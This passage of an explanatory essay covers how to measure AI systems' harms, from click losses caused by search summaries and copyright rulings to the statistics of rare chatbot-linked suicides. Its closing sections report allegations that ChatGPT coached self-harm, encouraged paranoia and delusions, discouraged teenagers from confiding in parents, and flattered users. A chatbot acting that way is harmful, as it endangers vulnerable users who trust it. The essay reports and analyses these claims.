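In the first case, everyone who still visits publishers' sites would have come anyway, so the summaries bring no new readers. In the second, publishers lose all their former visits and gain 28 from people who would not have clicked on a plain results page. The total is the same, but in the second case the sites that gain visits may not be the ones that lose them. Removing the summaries would then take away every visit some sites now get from these searches, whereas in the first case those sites would lose none.

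The truth is probably much closer to the first case. People who want to read more about a subject tend to click whether or not they see a summary. Links inside the summaries supplied only about 8 percent of clicks, or roughly 0.03 clicks per search. If summaries could create clicks only through their own links, they created one in at most 3 percent of searches and removed one in at most 21 percent. However, a summary can also mention something that leads the reader to click on an ordinary result.

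These bounds describe harm to websites, and a reader who didn't click may have been happy with the summary. They also leave out searches where clicks fell from three to one, because the outcome measures only whether anyone clicked.

### Tightening the bounds with covariates

Researchers can narrow the range with *covariates*, which are characteristics they know before the experiment starts, such as a person's age or the type of query. They calculate the bounds within each group and average them. The table shows two invented ways to split the searches into equal halves, both matching the overall rates of 46 and 28 percent.

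| Split | Searches with a click, without → with the summary | Clicks removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% → 28% | 18% to 46% |
| Quick questions / research | 10% → 2% / 82% → 54% | 18% to 28% |
| Definitions / product names | 50% → 10% / 42% → 46% | 20% to 46% |

The first split lowers the upper bound because people with quick questions rarely click, so the summaries can't have removed many clicks from them. The second raises the lower bound because, on average, the summaries help one half and hurt the other. In Agarwal and Sen's data, hiding summaries raised clicks by about 0.15 per search among people less comfortable with AI tools and 0.28 among those more comfortable. Because summaries reduced clicks in both groups, splitting people by comfort with AI tools would probably leave the lower bound at about 18 percent.

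Kallus applied the method to an experiment with unemployed people in France, who received standard benefits, publicly run job counselling or privately run counselling. Switching from private to public counselling would slightly raise the share who found work within six months. Without covariates, the data were consistent with the switch harming nobody. With covariates, the lower bound on the share harmed was above zero even after allowing for chance, so some people who would have found work with private counselling would not find it with public counselling. The data do not identify those people, but a researcher could start with groups that did worse on average.

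The bounds usually remain a range even with good covariates. Kallus proves that they shrink to a single number only if, in almost every group that received a different treatment, everyone would have the same outcome under at least one of the options.

In 2010, the economists Yanqin Fan and Sang Soo Park published bounds on the share of people harmed when outcomes fall on a scale, such as income. The lower bound compares people with and without AI at the income level where the gap between the two groups is biggest. For example, if 40 percent of illustrators earn less than $2,000 a month with AI and only 25 percent would earn $2,000 or less without it, at least 15 percent must have lost income. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) write in *Counterfactual Harm* that bounds for such outcomes tend to be uninformative under plausible assumptions.

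### Assuming that nobody is harmed

A researcher can also get a single number by assuming that the treatment harms nobody, which statisticians call *monotonicity*. The share helped is then exactly *p*₁ − *p*₀. This assumption is false for search summaries, which removed a click in at least 18 percent of searches. Assuming instead that summaries never create a click would put the share of searches in which they removed one at exactly 18 percent. That figure would be slightly wrong, because some people do discover a site through the sources a summary lists.

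*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) describes a test of monotonicity, the assumption that a drug never harms anyone, using data on people who choose for themselves whether to take it. If the assumption holds, their survival rate must lie between the rates in the treated and untreated groups of a randomized trial. A rate outside this range shows that the drug harms some people, but harm is still possible when the rate is inside it.

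### Combining a trial with people's own choices

Mueller and Pearl also show that data on people's choices can reveal harm that a trial can't. In their invented example, 49 percent of both men and women in a trial survive a disease with a drug, and 21 percent survive without it. These results are consistent with the drug killing anywhere from none to 21 percent of either group. After the drug goes on sale, 70 percent of both men and women take it. Among men, the survival rate is 70 percent both for those who take it and for those who don't. Among women, it is 27 percent for those who take it and 70 percent for those who don't.

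The men who took the drug and survived are 49 percent of all men (0.7 × 0.7). In the trial, 49 percent of the men given the drug survived, so the men who avoided it would all have died if they had taken it. The same reasoning works for the other groups.

| Survival | Men who took it | Men who avoided it | Women who took it | Women who avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 70% | 0% (deduced) | 27% | 100% (deduced) |
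| Without the drug | 0% (deduced) | 70% | 0% (deduced) | 70% |

The drug would therefore kill 21 percent of all men and no women. Those men would have survived without it. The drug would save 49 percent of men and 28 percent of women. The trial results are the same for both sexes despite these differences.

The example gives an exact answer because each group has an outcome that is certain with or without the drug, as Kallus's proof requires. The method also assumes that the trial and the survey cover the same kinds of people and that the drug works equally well whether patients choose it or a researcher assigns it. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that clinical experts rarely rely on the second assumption.

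Most data narrow the range without reducing it to a single figure. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, use the same trial results with a different invented survey, which lowers the maximum share of people the drug could harm from 21 to 16 percent. They then add a weaker version of monotonicity, that the drug never lowers anyone's *chance* of recovery, and the maximum falls to 11.5 percent.

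A similar study of search would need the click rates of people who can choose whether to see summaries. People who turn summaries off may be the ones who would have clicked less because of them, and the method uses that information.

### The case for relying on observable outcomes

Dawid and Senn (2023) argue in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* that doctors don't need to know what fraction of patients a treatment harms. Even after a patient takes a drug and recovers, nobody can know what would have happened without it. A doctor can instead choose the treatment with the better expected outcome for people like the patient.

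*Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) describes two definitions of harm. *Counterfactual harm* occurs when a patient does worse with the treatment than the same patient would have done without it. *Interventionist harm* occurs when patients with the same known characteristics have a worse expected outcome with the treatment than without it. An experiment can measure interventionist harm but usually not counterfactual harm. Sarvet and Stensrud say they promote neither approach, but most of their objections are to the counterfactual one.

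Sarvet and Stensrud point out that when the outcome is death, giving extra weight to counterfactual harm generally means that more people die. Suppose a doctor gives the drug only if it saves more than three times as many people as it kills. The drug saves 49 percent of men and kills 21 percent, which falls short of that ratio, so the doctor withholds it from all men. Out of 100 men, 21 survive, whereas 49 would have survived with the drug. Defenders of the rule would reply that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. Sarvet and Stensrud answer that no patient would ever find out which had happened, so nobody could check whether the policy was working as intended.

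If the doctor gives the drug only to men who would choose it, 70 survive, more than under either policy. This requires no counterfactual rule. Sarvet and Stensrud treat a patient's preference as another covariate, and the average effect is then positive for men who want the drug and negative for those who don't. They also prove that data on people's choices improve decisions based on averages if and only if the data raise the lower bound on harm. In their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), they conclude that the two analyses always agree on whether the data show harm.

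The disagreement is therefore about harm that the data allow but do not prove. An AI tutor might raise the pass rate in every group a school can identify and still cause some students to fail. Dawid and Senn would use the tutor, whereas a school that weighs harm more heavily would also want to know the upper bound on harm.

Even the meaning of the upper bound depends on how chance is assumed to work. Suppose each patient has a 50 percent chance of recovery, with or without a useless pill. If each patient's outcome is settled in advance, the pill harms nobody. If recovery depends partly on luck that would fall differently without the pill, as in Watson and Beckers's models, a quarter of patients fail to recover with the pill but would have recovered without it, and another quarter recover with it but would not have without it. Watson and Beckers suggest using the harm from a useless treatment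 as a baseline when deciding how much weight to give harm.

### What counts as harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, defend the counterfactual definition with the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Under either treatment, 80 percent of patients recover.

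| | Saved by the treatment | Killed by the treatment | Net gain in survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 30% | 0% | 30 points |
| Treatment 2 | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

Half of the 20 percent whom Treatment 2 kills would have survived without it, so it harms 10 percent of patients. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1, and that an algorithm based only on recovery rates could not reproduce this preference. They define harm as how much worse off a person is than under a *default* action, such as no treatment, and let a decision-maker give harm more weight than an equal benefit.

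A trial that recorded only survival would not distinguish the two treatments, because its results would be consistent with either one harming anywhere from 0 to 20 percent of patients. A doctor would need to know how the treatments work to tell them apart. If the deaths from Treatment 2 looked different from deaths caused by the disease, someone who favors judging treatments by observable outcomes could count them as a separate outcome and give them a lower value.

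Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, show that comparing what happened to a person with what would otherwise have happened can miss harm. In one example, a military drone bombs a refugee camp whose inhabitants a rebel group was about to kill. The refugees would have died either way, so by this comparison the drone did not harm them, though most people would say it did. The paper's definition of harm is instead based on what *caused* the outcome. To identify the cause, it can hold fixed some of what actually happened, such as the rebels killing nobody. With that held fixed, the refugees would have lived if the drone had not bombed the camp.

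The definition also compares the outcome with a default level of well-being, and people can disagree about the default. Suppose an AI system finds brain tumours more reliably than doctors do, but misses one that a doctor would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what a doctor would have achieved. The hospital says using the system is the best policy, so the fair comparison is with outcomes that could occur under that policy. Beckers and colleagues see it as an advantage that their definition makes this disagreement explicit. The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom they quote, instead concludes from such disputes that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" that better-behaved concepts should replace.

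Search summaries raise the same question. A Google summary may harm a site it cites if the default is a page with no summary, but not if the default is a summary that cites a competitor.

Comparing treatments by how many people they help and harm can also lead to a circle. In an invented example by Sawant and Stensrud, one-sixth of tuberculosis patients die without treatment, and the rest keep a dormant infection. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave half with a highly drug-resistant infection. Weak antibiotics cure one-sixth without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant infection. Strong antibiotics help at least as many people as they harm compared with no treatment, and so do weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. But weak antibiotics harm at least two-thirds of patients compared with no treatment. A doctor who switched whenever the new option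 helped at least as many people as it harmed would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, the worse of the two when compared with no treatment.

The circle arises because the count treats a small setback and a death as equal, and because the default changes with every switch. Richens and colleagues' measure depends on the size of the loss, and it ranks the options consistently if the default stays fixed. The interventionist approach also ranks them consistently once someone has put a value on each outcome, but Sawant and Stensrud show that reasonable-looking values can put the three options in any order.

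## Adding gains and losses into one figure

Counting the people an AI system helps and harms leaves out how much each of them gains or loses. A single net figure includes those amounts, but producing one requires choosing a common unit, a weight for each person, and a rule for acting on uncertain estimates.

### Units, weights and uncertainty

The usual unit is money. On the hypothetical poster site, buyers gained $5,000 a month from AI-made posters, the people selling them earned $9,000, and human designers lost $7,400. If we ignore production costs and the site's commission, the gains exceed the loss by $6,600. Economists take a positive sum to mean that the winners could repay the losers in full and still be better off, even if no one actually repays them.

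A plain sum also treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. A common alternative weights each person's dollars by the inverse of their income, which assumes that a 1 percent raise is worth the same to rich and poor. If designers live on $20,000 a year and everyone else in the example lives on $60,000, a designer's dollar counts three times as much as anyone else's.

| | Change per month | Equal weights | Designers' dollars count triple |
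|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | +$5,000 | +$5,000 | +$5,000 |
| Sellers of AI-made posters | +$9,000 | +$9,000 | +$9,000 |
| Human designers | −$7,400 | −$7,400 | −$22,200 |
| Sum | | +$6,600 | −$8,200 |

Opponents of such weights argue that a government should let the market grow and help the designers through taxes and benefits, which usually wastes less than blocking trade. This argument is much weaker if the designers never receive that help.

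A third approach is to report the gains and losses separately. This suits outcomes without an agreed price, such as a student's understanding of algebra. But somebody still has to decide whether to allow the posters, and that decision implies a relative weight for the gains and losses. Here the net effect becomes negative when a designer's dollar counts more than about 1.9 times as much as other people's, so anyone who allows the posters based on these figures is treating it as worth less than that. A report can state this break-even weight beside the separate amounts and leave the choice to the reader.

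The sign of a net figure can be uncertain even when the gain and the loss each differ clearly from zero. Suppose the $14,000 gain and the $7,400 loss each have a standard error of $3,000. If the two errors are independent, the net gain of $6,600 has a standard error of about $4,200, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of $1,700 to a gain of $14,900. A government would allow the posters if it followed the best estimate or banned things only on proof of net harm, but not if it required proof of net benefit.

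### A break-even calculation for search summaries

The same method gives a rough, purely illustrative figure for AI Overviews. The summaries reduce clicks to websites by about 0.10 per search, averaged over all searches. To put a dollar value on those clicks, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan assume that a page shows 3.7 ads that people see, that advertisers pay $3.28 to $9.37 per thousand ads shown, and that the publisher keeps 70 percent.

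| | Low price | High price |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's revenue per thousand page views | $8.50 | $24.28 |
| Revenue lost per search | 0.09 cents | 0.24 cents |
| Time a user must save per search to match it, at $20 an hour | 0.15 seconds | 0.44 seconds |

The break-even time is very short because a page view earns a publisher only one or two cents. Counting a publisher's dollar as three would raise the break-even time to at most 1.3 seconds. If each visitor opened two pages, it would double.

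However, nobody has measured the time users save. Based on the earlier rough figures, the net saving per search could be anywhere from slightly negative to several seconds, a range much wider than the break-even time. Valuing fractions of a second at an hourly wage is also debatable, since an extra 0.4 seconds is too short to use.

If advertisers move their spending from publishers' sites to ads inside the summaries, the publishers' loss is Google's gain, and the two cancel in a plain sum. The publishers are still worse off, and the users who save time don't pay them. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that platforms share advertising revenue with the sites behind an answer, for instance by *Shapley value*, which pays each source its average contribution over every order in which the sources could have been added. If either of two sites would have been enough for a summary, removing one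 changes nothing, so a rule that pays each site for what would be lost without it would pay neither, while the Shapley value would split the payment equally between them.

The calculation also assumes that publishers keep writing as much as before. Suppose lost revenue leads some of them to stop, and one search in a hundred then takes the user an extra minute. Searches would take 0.6 seconds longer on average, which is more than the break-even time at the high price. A small effect on the supply of pages could therefore matter more than the lost revenue.

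### A model of collapsing knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this kind of loop for knowledge in general. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a doctor's knowledge of medicine and of the patient. A doctor who makes the effort to learn about a patient also adds a little to the shared knowledge, but gets no reward for doing so. An AI system that advises on the patient gives the doctor less reason to make that effort, so the doctor learns less and the shared knowledge grows more slowly.

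In the simplest version of the model, a person's payoff is

*G*(*X*) × *G*(*Y*) − cost of effort

where *X* is the precision of general knowledge, *Y* is the precision of knowledge about the particular case, and *G* turns precision into the chance of being right. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error. Both the person's effort and the AI's accuracy raise *Y*. General knowledge also goes out of date, as when a new disease appears. If *N* is the precision that people's efforts add in one period and *D* is the variance that change adds, the next period's stock *X*′ follows from

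1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *N*) + *D*

Whether general knowledge can collapse depends on the *elasticity* of effort, the percentage by which people change their effort when its reward changes by 1 percent. Collapse is possible when the elasticity is above 4. When general knowledge, *X*, is very scarce, the reward for effort is proportional to the square root of *X*, while the effort needed to keep *X* steady is proportional to its square. If *X* halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter of its previous level. With an elasticity of 2, actual effort falls only to a half, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, actual effort falls to an eighth, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

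Above an elasticity of 4, a sufficiently accurate AI makes collapse certain whatever the starting point. Below 4, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge but doesn't create a trap. In both cases, under a mild technical condition, long-run welfare may rise at first as accuracy increases, but it eventually falls. MIT Stone Center's summary of the policy result recommends a temporary moratorium on such AI to rebuild knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. The best cap may be close to the accuracy that causes collapse, though. For very large communities, the paper shows that the ideal accuracy is a fixed fraction of that threshold, and more than 80 percent of it when the elasticity is above 4. A regulator who overestimated the threshold by a quarter could therefore set a cap that caused the collapse.

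*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge, and that the recommended policy is politically infeasible. An elasticity of 4 is high, since people would cut their effort by about a third if its reward fell by a tenth. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider AI systems that add some general knowledge, in which case knowledge settles at a low level instead of zero.

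Another assumption, which may matter more, is that knowing everything about a particular case is worthless to someone without general knowledge. In the model, even perfect AI advice therefore has no value after a collapse. But a chatbot that tells a patient which drug to take has already applied general medical knowledge, so the patient needs to know very little, at least while the chatbot's knowledge is up to date.

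The paper cites the fall in Stack Overflow posts and a study of Wikipedia by Lyu and colleagues as evidence that the loop has begun. The evidence that Stack Overflow posts fell is good, but it doesn't give the elasticity. If posts fell by 25 percent because ChatGPT cut the reward for posting by 7 percent, the elasticity would be about 4. If the reward fell by 25 percent, it would be 1. The Wikipedia study is weaker evidence because the fall in edits it found could be due to chance. Neither study measured how much people know.

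The design of the AI system may also matter. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AI systems that pool what people know. In this model, systems trained on local or specialised data always improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system worsens learning in at least one respect. A system that updates too quickly cannot reliably improve learning.

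### Open-source software

Open-source programmers give their software away, but they can earn money when people who read its documentation buy a paid version or hire them. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an AI agent chooses and installs the software instead, so that nobody visits the project's site. The agent makes existing software easier to use and new software cheaper to write, but it also removes the visits that brought programmers income.

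If agents handle 70 percent of use, the paper's preferred parameters imply that software becomes about 49 percent more useful and the cost of writing new software falls by 12 percent. Because of the lower cost, programmers could lose 11 percent of revenue per user without writing less software. But if only direct users bring in money, revenue per user falls by 70 percent.

Whether users gain or lose depends on the time period. In the short run, programmers use agents but everyone else still visits the projects' sites, and the paper's formulas imply that users gain about 5 percent. In the long run, the number of shared packages falls by 70 percent, and users are about 36 percent worse off even though each package is easier to use.

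The long-run loss depends heavily on how readily users switch from one package to another. Koren and colleagues had no estimate of this for open-source software, so they set the parameter at 1.5, based on a study of video games. Raising it to 2.5, with the other parameters unchanged, shrinks the loss from 36 to about 9 percent. They argue that software packages are harder to swap than games, which would make the loss larger than 36 percent.

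The model also leaves out companies that sell software to many clients through licences or subscriptions. Large enterprises bought about 69 percent of open-source services in 2022. If their purchases kept 69 percent of programmers' revenue safe from AI agents, total revenue per user would still fall by about 22 percent, twice the drop the model allows before supply shrinks. To maintain supply, 84 percent of revenue would have to be safe, or people who use agents would have to bring in 84 percent as much as direct users. The paper proposes that AI companies pay programmers according to how often agents use their packages, much as Spotify pays musicians.

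The main measured evidence for the loop in open-source software comes from Tailwind CSS, a popular tool for designing websites. Its creator reported in 2026 that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40 percent since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80 percent, although more people than ever were using it. This fits the model, but it is a before-and-after comparison for one company, and fewer visits alone may not explain a revenue loss twice as large. The paper does not measure whether programmers have started to share fewer projects because of AI, the step that would harm users.

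### Market harm under American copyright law

Under American law, copying without permission is lawful if it is *fair use*, which judges decide by weighing four factors rather than simply adding up gains and losses. The factors are the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the original's market or value. The fourth factor mainly concerns the copyright owner's loss, so an increase in total sales does not cancel it. The public's gain can still count. In a case about legal research, a trial court first wanted a jury to decide whether protecting the creator or the copier better served the public, but Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) reports that the court later ruled for the creator without a jury.

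Two federal judges in California disagreed in June 2025 about how the fourth factor of fair use applies to AI. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI on copyrighted books was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not (Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025)). The piracy ruling led to one of the largest copyright settlements in US history, according to *Training on Trial* (2026). Alsup dismissed the worry about competing AI-generated books, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well (PYMNTS).

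Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria took that worry seriously, warning that AI could flood the market with "endless images, songs, articles and books" (Insurance Journal (2025)). Under this argument, known as *market dilution*, AI works can reduce a book's sales by being so numerous, even if they copy none of its sentences. Chhabria nevertheless ruled for Meta. He found its use of the books highly transformative, meaning that it served a new purpose, so the thirteen authors had to win decisively on market harm, and they had no evidence of it (PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026)). According to Mondaq's *From Input to Impact*, any "meaningful evidence on market dilution at all" would have let their case continue.

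Other courts do not have to follow Chhabria's view of dilution. Lee (2025) disagreed with the passage and told a Senate committee that it was not part of the decision. The US Copyright Office had endorsed dilution in a report, which *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* criticises for relying on a new and untested theory.

The studies in earlier sections provide the kind of evidence that the authors who sued in *Kadrey* lacked, but they do not quite answer the legal question. Goldberg and Lam found that AI images reduced sales of human-made ones while total sales grew. They think this may justify some payment to the owners of training material, but they do not attempt a full welfare analysis. They compare markets with and without AI images, whereas a court deciding whether a company could copy certain works would need to compare its AI system with one trained without those works. Leaving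 out one author's books would probably change almost nothing, while leaving out every copyrighted book might change a great deal, so the measured harm depends on whether the court considers authors one at a time or together. The evidence is also weaker for books than for images, since authors who were already publishing before chatbots have kept up their output.

Authors can also claim the fees that AI companies would have paid for permission. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues that a real market for such licences already exists and that losing it counts as harm. But a company owes no fee if its use is fair, so a court that counts the lost fee as harm partly assumes that the use is unfair.

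On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training. It ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used summaries of legal rulings from Westlaw, a research service, to train a rival search tool (Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*). ROSS advertised against Westlaw, and some law firms switched. This was ordinary substitution by a direct competitor, so the court did not need the dilution theory. The tool also returned passages from existing rulings without writing anything new, so the decision gives little guidance on chatbots that write novels.

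A larger test is pending in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing the combined cases that newspapers and authors brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. Both sides asked in September for a ruling without a trial, and on November 6 Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups (Hendrix (2026), *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works, and several briefs oppose the market dilution argument (Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The US government has also sided with OpenAI and Microsoft on fair use (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*).

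Music publishers are suing Anthropic in California over song lyrics. At an October 21 hearing, the judge seemed open to the idea that AI-written "mash-up" lyrics could be fair use (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). Nine days later, she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output the case covered (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

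## Measuring rare and severe harms from chatbots

Net effects are easiest to estimate when nearly every use contributes a little to the total, as each search does to publishers' income. They are harder to estimate for chatbots that people use for emotional support. The likely benefits of these chatbots, such as a slightly better mood, are common and mild, while the worst harms critics attribute to them, such as suicide or a psychotic episode, are rare and severe. A trial with a few hundred participants will almost never include one of these events.

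Researchers know more about which harms chatbots can cause than about how often those harms occur. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* that listed 22 types of mental health harm from 119 papers. The review concluded that it remains unclear how often even well-known faults, such as invented facts and flattery, occur and how they affect users.

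### What the trials could detect

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest experiments, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or free). Participants rated their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

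Loneliness fell very slightly over the four weeks, and so did contact with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes, as the researchers acknowledge. People who talked to the chatbot for longer ended up slightly lonelier and more dependent on it. But they chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month may have talked more. The voice groups were less lonely than the text group by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Participants were randomly assigned to these groups, but the researchers adjusted the comparison for time spent, which the voices increased.

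The results include only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The researchers excluded anyone who skipped the daily task three days in a row or returned a survey more than 72 hours late, and a person in crisis might do either. The remaining participants averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the study has no data on people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day.

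*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, in 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. At random, 106 people got Therabot immediately and 104 went on a waiting list. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent among users with depression and 31 percent among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by an average of 19 percent among users at risk of an eating disorder.

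Those percentages compare people with their own earlier condition, and people who seek help when they feel worst often improve anyway. Stronger evidence is that all three groups improved more than the waiting list after both four and eight weeks. But people on a waiting list get no attention and no hope of quick relief, so the trial can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the chatbot's advice. Staff also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts, and corrected the chatbot's replies 13 times, so the result applies to a chatbot supervised by people.

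In the newest trial, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), researchers paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19, and general wellbeing did not change detectably. The researchers had planned the study to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations. About 26 percent of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14 percent of the 14-day group. This difference could distort such a small effect, although a reweighted analysis gave a similar result. Only people willing to quit for $40 a week could take part, so the study probably missed those who depended most on ChatGPT.

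Other results from 2026 vary because the products and comparisons differ. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students with an app that encourages them to connect with other people became less lonely than students without it. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that distressed students had less anxiety after 12 weeks with a conversational AI than after group therapy. But *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a year of access to a chatbot reduced neither anxiety nor depression among new and expectant mothers. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) has a stronger design, comparing a therapy chatbot with both ChatGPT and no chatbot, but it included only 185 people, and groups of about 60 can reliably show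 only differences of roughly half a standard deviation or more.

Many of these trials also exclude the people most at risk. Therabot's registry entry, Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression Anxiety and Eating Disorders*, excludes anyone in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis. *LLM-powered socially assistive robot-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy exercises* excluded students with moderately severe or severe depression, after consultation with an ethics board, because nobody had tested the system before. These precautions are sensible, but no one screens the users of a public chatbot. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* cites data showing that nearly half of people with mental health conditions who use AI use it for psychological support.

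### How many people a trial of deaths would need

*Statistical power* is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₀ is the risk without the chatbot and *p*₁ the risk with it. The 1.96 comes from the usual 95 percent standard of evidence and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. Suicide kills about 14 in 100,000 Americans a year. If a chatbot cut that by 10 percent, to 12.6, the calculation would be 7.85 × 0.000266 / 0.000014², or about 10.7 million people in each group for a year.

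| Effect on deaths | Deaths per 100,000 with the chatbot | People needed in each group for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Down 10% | 12.6 | 10.7 million |
| Up 10% | 15.4 | 11.8 million |
| Up 50% | 21 | 560,000 |
| Doubled | 28 | 170,000 |

The groups must be so large because death counts vary by chance. Among 10.7 million people without the chatbot we would expect about 1,490 deaths, and among the same number with it about 1,340. The expected gap of 150 deaths is only 2.8 times its standard deviation of about 53. In a trial with a thousand people in each group, the expected gap would be about one-seventieth of a death.

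A trial without any deaths is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe. If an event happens to none of *n* people, the upper end of the 95 percent interval for its risk is about 3/*n*. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports a trial that gave 81 adults a version of the Woebot chatbot with generative AI for two weeks, with no follow-up. Even if nobody had been seriously harmed, the data would have been compatible with serious harm to about 3.7 percent of users.

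### How an average gain can hide deaths

In an invented example, a million people use a chatbot for a year. Each gains one point on a 100-point scale of wellbeing, and the chatbot causes 20 suicides that would not otherwise have happened. The average gain is still almost exactly one point, so the deaths can't be detected from it, just as the fraction of people harmed can't generally be worked out from an average. A trial with a thousand of these users would have about a 2 percent chance of including any of the 20, and even then nobody would know that the chatbot had caused the death.

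Whether the chatbot does more good than harm depends on how much weight the points and the deaths are given. If a point is worth a hundredth of a year in full health, users gain 10,000 years, and if each death costs 40 years, the loss is 800 years. It would take 250 deaths, or 25 per 100,000 users, to cancel the gain, and that would nearly triple the suicide rate. Detecting an increase that large would still take about 67,000 people in each group, over a hundred times as many as in any of the trials above. This calculation also assumes that enough small gains can make up for a death, which many people reject.

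### Counting users in distress

Companies can observe far more people than any trial can. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.15 percent of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For every 100 million weekly users, that is 150,000 and 70,000 people.

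OpenAI warns that small differences in method can greatly change numbers this low. A reported 0.15 percent could come from a true rate of 0.1 percent if the detector finds nine in ten cases and wrongly flags six in every 10,000 other users, or from a true rate of 0.25 percent if it finds six in ten cases and wrongly flags no one.

Even a perfect count would have no comparison group. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a plan to die may have had it for months, may have got worse during the conversations, or may be safer because the chatbot suggested a crisis line. The count could even rise because people in distress found the chatbot helpful and came back. It helps in deciding how much effort to put into safeguards, because it shows how many people a bad reply could reach, but it can't show how the chatbot affected them.

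### Lawsuits and case reports

On October 14, 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa accuses ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona says the chatbot at times discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents or friends. Florida had already sued in June (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). Fortune (2025) reported seven earlier private suits, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, claiming that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and delusions even when they had no history of mental illness.

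These are allegations, and the legal question differs from the statistical one. A consumer protection case depends largely on how a company behaved and what it told its customers, so a state could win without showing that ChatGPT raised the suicide rate. In a wrongful death suit, the court does consider cause, but only for one person's death. Chat logs can show what the chatbot wrote and when, and a court can use them to judge whether the chatbot contributed to that death. The logs can also reveal a kind of failure that no tester had thought of.

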